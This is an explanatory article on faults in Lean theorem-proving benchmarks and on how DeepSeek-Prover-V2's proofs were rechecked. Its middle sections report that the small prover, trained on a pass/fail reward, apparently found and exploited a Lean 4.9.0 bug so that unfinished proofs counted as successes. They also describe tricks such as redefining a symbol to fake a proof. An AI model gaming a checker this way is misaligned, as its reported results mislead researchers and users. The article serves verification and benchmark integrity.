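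Ünsal had believed that Numina's version of miniF2F, which Kimina used, included all the corrections made by Harmonic, another company building AI for mathematics. But Harmonic had fixed this exponent and Numina had not. Zhu submitted a correction that afternoon, and Ünsal accepted it fifteen minutes later. After that, Numina's test set differed slightly from the one on which Kimina had set its record.

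### One benchmark, many versions

When Zhu reported the problem, Rute wrote, "MiniF2F is a mess." The benchmark's creators had written its Lean statements for Lean 3, an older, incompatible version, and several groups had since translated and corrected them separately. Rute presumed that most papers used Kaiyu Yang's translation, *miniF2F-lean4*, which now carries a warning that it is not regularly maintained. DeepSeek distributed a version with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, and Numina and Harmonic had their own.

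Rute considered Harmonic's version of the benchmark the cleanest, but the original test set would not be a fair test of a model trained on Harmonic's training set. Harmonic's *One month in* explains that the company shuffled all 488 problems and redivided them into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. About 196 of the 244 original test problems would have landed in the new training set, and mathd_algebra_275 is one of them.

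In his list of 5 May, Rute said DeepSeek could either keep using Numina's version, where the records were, or take Harmonic's statements and restore the original split. He begged the team not to create another version without consensus. Less than five hours later, Justin Asher posted Harmonic's statements in the original split. The 2026 audit supports Rute's opinion of them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found no machine-certified defects in Harmonic's statements, one in Numina's and six in Yang's. But their checks can't detect every weakened problem. In one miniF2F problem, the solver has to evaluate a newly defined operation at 2 and 6, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Harmonic reduced this to the bare sum 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

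Rute also warned that a team could raise its score just by switching to a corrected version. Some vacuous problems would stop giving free credit, but he guessed that more problems were false than vacuous, so provers would gain on balance. Ospanov and colleagues later made a suitable test possible by correcting over 300 statements and running the same models, with 32 attempts per problem, before and after. In the edition closest to the original, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did as follows:

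| Test problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that were unprovable | 0 | 5 |
| 40 that were simplified | 36 | 29 |
| 45 that were excessively simplified | 37 | 27 |
| All 244 | 179 (73.4%) | 166 (68.1%) |

Repairing false statements helps a prover, as Rute said, but he had compared only false problems with vacuous ones, and the weakened problems turned out to matter more. The model lost 17 solutions when their difficulty was restored and gained five from the repairs. The effect of correcting a benchmark therefore depends on which faults a team fixes. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the Kimina team had reported fixing five unprovable statements. Those fixes alone could raise a score on the test half by up to two points and could not lower it.

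### Fixing a benchmark or freezing it

Kevin Buzzard had described the difficulty with correcting benchmarks in May 2024. Anyone who notices a wrong statement wants to fix it, but a fix changes the dataset, so earlier papers' percentages no longer refer to the same test. Some earlier successes may disappear if a model solved a problem only by exploiting, say, Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0. Buzzard thought researchers like Xin could do little about this, since the fault lay with the datasets.

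Myers replied that the right choice depends on the purpose. A fixed benchmark may be appropriate for comparing AIs. But a team that wants to tell outsiders what its AI achieved has to correct mistakes, because the benchmark's contents need to match a simple description, such as all the IMO problems from certain years. A year later, Wieser gave dataset owners the same choice. They could freeze a dataset and admit that it might not contain the real contest questions, or keep updating it to stay faithful to them.

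Freezing a faulty benchmark doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. DeepSeek and Kimina were given the same version of mathd_algebra_275, and the model that found the contradiction in it got credit. Auguste Poiroux preferred a living dataset with numbered versions, and suggested a leaderboard that would list the version used for each score. He had experience with faulty benchmarks. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in ProofNet, an undergraduate benchmark, and Rute was recommending Poiroux's corrected version. Numbered versions would let readers see which scores are comparable, but someone would still have to rerun the older models.

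Several versions of miniF2F are in use. Among 2026 papers, *Pythagoras-Prover* uses the Kimina revision, while *Compile to Compress* uses the version that came with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. For *Discover and Prove* (2026), Lean experts re-examined the benchmark and repaired about 15 more mismatches. Google DeepMind evaluates AlphaProof on its own corrected version, *MiniF2F*, and Reservoir's *minif2f* (2026) lists a release from 23 April. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that researchers often don't specify which version they used. Readers can sometimes narrow it down from the results. Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem, so Mistral can't have used a version that still contained false statements.

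## Rechecking DeepSeek-Prover-V2, May 2025 to 2026

### A record and two printed proofs

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released with ProverBench, set records on both main benchmarks. On 30 April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that its largest version, with 671 billion parameters, had proved 217 of the 244 problems (88.9%) in miniF2F's test half, with 8,192 attempts at each. Kimina-Prover had reached 80.7% with the same number of attempts two weeks earlier. On PutnamBench, DeepSeek reported solving 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, up from Kimina's record of 10.

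To train DeepSeek-Prover-V2, DeepSeek first had a general-purpose model sketch a proof in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` at each intermediate step, and a small prover with seven billion parameters tried to fill the gaps. The large model learned from the completed proofs and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote many proofs and received a reward of 1 for each one the checking software accepted and 0 for the rest. An invalid proof that the software wrongly accepted also received a reward of 1.

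George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, wrote in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* that 49 was "a huge improvement over previous bests" and asked the team for the proofs so he could check them. Rute wrote that evening, "This is impressive work!" Around midnight, Joseph Myers asked whether Tsoukalas would also check that the proofs solved the intended problems, in case some of the formal statements were wrong.

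The next day Wang Jingting, who had tried the seven-billion-parameter version and thought it worked very well, noticed that neither of its two PutnamBench proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove anything of substance. Rute agreed that the proof he looked at was suspicious, because it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. He thought that either PutnamBench had a faulty statement or DeepSeek's checking software had a bug. If the software had a bug, he feared that the team's numbers "might be much too high".

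The cause was DeepSeek's use of Lean 4.9.0, a version from July 2024 that in some cases failed to report that a proof was unfinished. Two of Kimina's authors, Mantas Baksys and Marco Dos Santos, reported that their own checker flagged such proofs as incomplete, and Pietro Monticone confirmed that both printed proofs were unfinished.

### One bad proof in 439

DeepSeek had not published its other PutnamBench proofs, but it had released its miniF2F solutions, and Rute asked whether anyone would check them all. Auguste Poiroux did so within half an hour and found nothing wrong. Five minutes later Monticone pointed out an unfinished proof in the validation half. Like DeepSeek's software, Poiroux's had missed it because it relied on Lean's warnings.

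Over the next few days, other people repeated the check in different ways. Deming Xu compiled the files overnight on a laptop and counted 217 test solutions and 222 validation solutions, which matched the paper's totals. A user called RexWang ran an axiom check on the files, and GasStationManager adapted their own tool, SafeVerify, to the old version of Lean. They all found the same single bad proof. One other file, about the number of integers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, had failed on some machines, but only because checking it took about 18 gigabytes of memory. It passed on a larger computer.

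RexWang also tried the files in Lean 4.19.0, then the current release, which rejected 73 of them. Most of these failed because Mathlib had renamed some of its theorems since 2024 and the proofs still used the old names, not because the reasoning was bad. A team upgrading from an old version of Lean therefore can't just install the new one and rerun its proofs.

Three proofs were bad in total, two printed in the appendix and one among the 439 released solutions. The released one was in the validation half, so it did not affect the 88.9% score on the test half. Removing it would lower the validation score from 91.0% to 90.6%.

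### Rute's overstatement, and where he was right

On the evening of 1 May, before most of these checks were finished, Rute announced in bold type that an AI had probably found and exploited a bug in Lean. He first called it a "soundness bug". The mathematician Patrick Massot objected that this term means precisely that the kernel accepts a proof of something false, and the kernel had never accepted these proofs. He advised Rute to "stick to facts" and said the main fault was in DeepSeek's software, which had not made sure that the kernel accepted each proof.

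Rute withdrew the term but still thought the matter serious. He said that almost no Lean users run a separate check on finished proofs, and that a student could use the same trick to cheat on an assignment. He also claimed that an axiom check would have missed the bad miniF2F proof, which was wrong for the version DeepSeek used. While investigating, Thomas Zhu had found an unrelated fault in the axiom check of a newer release, and Rute had confused the two. About an hour after his announcement, Rute wrote that he was being "too sensationalist" and apologised.

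Both printed PutnamBench proofs contained the same odd step, and Rute suspected that it had helped to hide the gap. Zhu thought the resemblance was a coincidence and doubted that the model had found anything so specific. After testing it overnight, Zhu wrote, "I need to take back much of what I said earlier." The step had helped to hide the gap, and since the small model used it for no mathematical reason, Zhu now believed that the model had "actually discovered and exploited" the fault.

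The first version of the paper contains further evidence for this. Ren and colleagues had noticed the odd step and described it as a skill the small model had learned through reinforcement learning. They said it helped solve some of the 13 PutnamBench problems that the small model solved and the large model could not. Those 13 would have raised DeepSeek's total from 49 to 62. On miniF2F, ProofNet and ProverBench, reasoning first and using the larger model both improved scores. On PutnamBench, however, the small model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly and only 11 when it reasoned first, while the large model solved only 16 when writing directly. If all 13 extra solutions were false, the small model's 23 would become 10, and the PutnamBench scores would follow the same pattern as the others. DeepSeek has not released these proofs, so nobody outside the company can confirm the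 number.

Rute had wondered why the model didn't use the trick everywhere if it could "solve" anything that way. On PutnamBench, the small model may have used it for more than half of its solutions. Nothing in its training discouraged the trick. GasStationManager expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit such a fault after finding it by chance. In the thread, Rute mentioned a milder case from his own field. The Graph2Tac project had run into an axiom that implied a contradiction, which the team had not thought to check for.

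### The checks Rute asked for

Rute asked Huajian Xin about the software. Xin had led the first DeepSeek-Prover paper but left the company before the second version was finished. He said that version 1.5 had judged proofs by Lean's warning messages and that version 2 probably did the same. The current team was on holiday, so on 5 May Rute left it a list of requests, some of them about the errors in ProverBench and miniF2F. He also asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof behind its scores with four methods and to report any change. The table shows how each method would have handled the bad miniF2F proof.

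| Check | What it does | Result on the bad proof | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Lean compiles every file and prints any errors | Missed | Whatever Lean fails to report |
| Axiom check | Lean lists the assumptions behind a named theorem | Caught | A changed statement |
| Kernel replay, with the tool lean4checker | The kernel checks the compiled theorems again | Missed | A changed statement or an added axiom |
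| Comparison, with Rob Lewis's autograder | A program looks for the required theorem, with the right statement and no forbidden axioms | Caught | An error in the reference statement |

Kernel replay would have missed the problem here, although Rute called it the gold standard in general. Lean adds each theorem it accepts to a list of established results, and kernel replay rechecks what is on that list. Lean had never added this theorem, so the replay would have found nothing wrong. An axiom check, by contrast, is run on one theorem by name, and it would have returned an error because no such theorem existed.

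The comparison is needed because Lean code before a theorem can change what the theorem means. Deming Xu demonstrated this with a file that seemed to prove that 2 equals √2. An earlier line had redefined the square-root symbol to do nothing, so the theorem meant that 2 equals 2. SafeVerify rejected the file. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted file that contains the statement with a sorry in place of the proof, replays the submission through the kernel, and allows only the three standard axioms. However, its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, warns that code could tamper with files while Lean is compiling it, and recommends compiling in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

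Lewis had written his autograder to mark students' homework, and Rute didn't think it was a lasting solution for AI research. Rute asked DeepSeek to use a newer version of Lean for its next model. He also wanted Tsoukalas to verify the PutnamBench solutions officially, with an axiom check and ideally a kernel replay. Tsoukalas replied less than four hours later that DeepSeek had already sent him the proofs.

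### From 49 to 47

The doubts had meanwhile spread beyond the forum. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who raised concerns about faulty formal statements and cited the Zulip discussion of the PutnamBench proofs. On 6 May Kevin Buzzard asked how many PutnamBench problems the model had really solved, because his slide for a talk in Oxford three hours later read "about 40".

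Rute answered that nobody on the forum knew, but he expected the final number to be "very close" to 49. The small model had produced the two faulty PutnamBench proofs, while the large model had produced the 49. The recheck of miniF2F had found only one bad proof. He added that a single number meant little without the size of the model and the number of attempts. Buzzard told his audience that DeepSeek might well have smashed the record, but that official confirmation was still to come.

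Tsoukalas reported on 3 June that all 49 proofs had passed SafeVerify. But when he compared them with the original problems, he found small errors in two of the formal statements that made them much easier than they should have been. He sent DeepSeek corrected versions, and the score became 47 out of 657. He still considered the model "a step change improvement in AI for Math".

Rute's forecast was therefore accurate, much more so than his fear on 1 May that the numbers might be far too high. Both lost problems had faulty statements, which Myers had asked about on the first night. Checking the proofs alone would not have found these faults. Myers also pointed out in May that some of the unsolved problems were probably false as written. He thought this hardly mattered for a model that had solved 49 of 657, but would matter once scores reached 80% or 90%.

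DeepSeek revised its paper that summer, and on 4 August Rute told the thread that it now described the exploit. According to GasStationManager, the new version said that the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems, but that such behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the large model's output. GasStationManager doubted the claim about the large model because DeepSeek had removed the bad miniF2F proof from its released files and lowered one entry in a table of the large model's results from 18 solved problems to 17. These changes suggested that the large model had written the proof.

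Judging by the first version of the paper, however, the bad proof probably came from the small prover, and DeepSeek's statement about the large model may well be correct. The paper's table credits 222 validation problems to the large model, but according to the caption, the team collected these results throughout training and ran the finished large model only on the problems that remained. That run solved two more problems, both from the AIME. The other 220, including all 18 in the entry that DeepSeek later changed, match the 90.2% that the paper attributes to the general-purpose model and the small prover working together.

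Rute also noticed that the revised paper gave an example of the model exploiting contradictory hypotheses in a problem from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. DeepSeek had thus confirmed in print both kinds of false success that the forum had worried about. Its team never joined the discussion, and Xin had warned in May that the team rarely talked to the public.

### Goedel-Prover-V2 and the ProofGate audit

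DeepSeek's records lasted less than three months. In July 2025 the Goedel team announced a model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek's. *Goedel-Prover-V2* reports 88.1% on miniF2F with 32 attempts, or 90.4% when the model could correct its mistakes, and 86 PutnamBench problems solved with 184 attempts.

Rute did not post in *Discussion*, the forum thread that Davis (2025) started about the model, but other people asked the kind of question he usually asks. Shreyas Srinivas asked what pass@32 meant here, and two members of the team explained that with self-correction the model could revise each failed attempt twice after seeing Lean's error messages. It could therefore write up to 96 drafts for a single problem, which makes the 90.4% hard to compare with an ordinary pass@32 score, although the two modes differ by only five or six problems. Another user, Huỳnh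 Trần Khanh, tried the model on a personal list of geometry theorems and found that it rarely succeeded. Rute had recommended this sort of trial outside the benchmarks, though this one was informal.

According to another post in the thread, the model depended on the same "ancient" Lean and Mathlib as the Chinese companies' provers. That made an independent check of its proofs especially desirable, and an audit later tried to carry one out. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, examined the proofs that three teams had released:

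- **DeepSeek-Prover-V2:** all 438 remaining miniF2F proofs passed, using only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Kimina-Prover:** 186 of 197 proofs passed on the same terms. The other 11 passed only if the auditors also trusted Lean's compiler.
- **Goedel-Prover-V2:** the files released as miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, each with a sorry where the proof should be.

The 11 Kimina proofs use a command called native_decide, which settles a question by running compiled code. Rute had explained to another user in May 2025 that the kernel does not check the computation, and that careless use of the command can prove a contradiction. The audit did not find any of the 11 theorems to be false. Still, 197 out of 244 matches Kimina's headline score of 80.7%, and the released proofs support only 76.2% under the stricter rule.

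The finding about Goedel-Prover-V2 doesn't show that its scores are wrong either. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it again. But nobody can check from those files whether the proofs behind the 88.1% were sound, and Yang and colleagues note that the paper doesn't mention this.

They also used a language model to compare the meaning of each formal statement with its English original, and it flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's miniF2F test items as mismatched. Human experts in another project had found a similar rate, but the model and the experts may have flagged different problems, so this is weaker evidence than the proof checks.

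By July 2026 these scores looked modest, because Mistral's Leanstral 1.5 had solved all of miniF2F and 87% of PutnamBench. Myers had said that faulty statements would begin to matter in that range.

### A standard checker

On 4 May 2025, the day before he posted his list, Rute asked for a single checking tool that the Lean community would endorse and support. He wanted it to replay proofs through the kernel, reject unapproved axioms and compare theorems with reference statements, and to work for anything from homework to prize problems. He repeated the request in a separate thread on 6 May, asking for the support of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

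The FRO has since built such a tool, called Comparator. Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* (2025) dates the tool's code repository to 6 June 2025, a month after Rute's request. Niels Voss, who later compiled a history of these discussions, thought that the request might have inspired it. Comparator compiles a submission in a sandbox, exports the result and replays it through the kernel. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes an option to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. This would help if Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, such as the one Mario Carneiro found in May 2025, which Lean's developers then fixed.

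Rute (2025) was still not satisfied on 28 December, when he wrote in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that Comparator was "at best, in beta" and that he didn't know whether anyone used it. His concern had moved from benchmarks to new mathematics. He wrote that AI could clearly prove new results by then, and that the open questions were whether it could prove especially interesting ones and formalize them in Lean. Amateurs were also beginning to offer Lean code as evidence for their claims, and the community had no clear guidance for them. Rute did not want to turn outsiders away. As a mathematician, he had twice seen complete outsiders prove theorems close to his field, in papers that were unreadable but turned out to be correct.

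Rute proposed better documentation, thorough testing of Comparator and a collection of "challenge files", in which a trusted person states an open problem in Lean and leaves the proof blank. Buzzard doubted that cranks would read any of it. Rute worried that he was giving too much attention to deliberate or accidental cheating, which had been rare so far. The DeepSeek case was one of the few examples he could give. These are his last known public comments on the subject, and he does not appear to have commented on the provers released in 2026.

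Comparator became the standard soon afterwards. In February 2026, *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) tested AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures, using a list of banned words and an axiom check to verify the proofs. Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was "the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs". James Hanson added that lean4checker, Rute's gold standard of the previous May, was only good for catching basic tampering. The benchmark's one success, Google's Gemini 3 Flash's supposed solution to an open problem, turned out to be a trivial bound that mathematicians already knew. Somebody had wrongly labelled the formal statement as open, and Comparator could not have detected that.

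Other projects have adopted the tool. Lean uses it to verify entries on its official leaderboard for AI formalization. Lewis's autograder now uses it to confirm verdicts, according to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*. The company Axiom offers it to customers in its *comparator* as a slower, more thorough check. Mistral, Rute's employer, keeps its own version of SafeVerify, also listed on Reservoir.

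When OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026, it included a Comparator check and a list of the axioms behind each main theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader must still read twelve formal statements, rather than 249 pages, to know whether the Lean code proves what OpenAI says.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that within a year an AI-written proof will pass Comparator and be discussed by at least two experienced Lean programmers, but that no one will discover that it is flawed for at least 48 hours. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement would count as a flaw.
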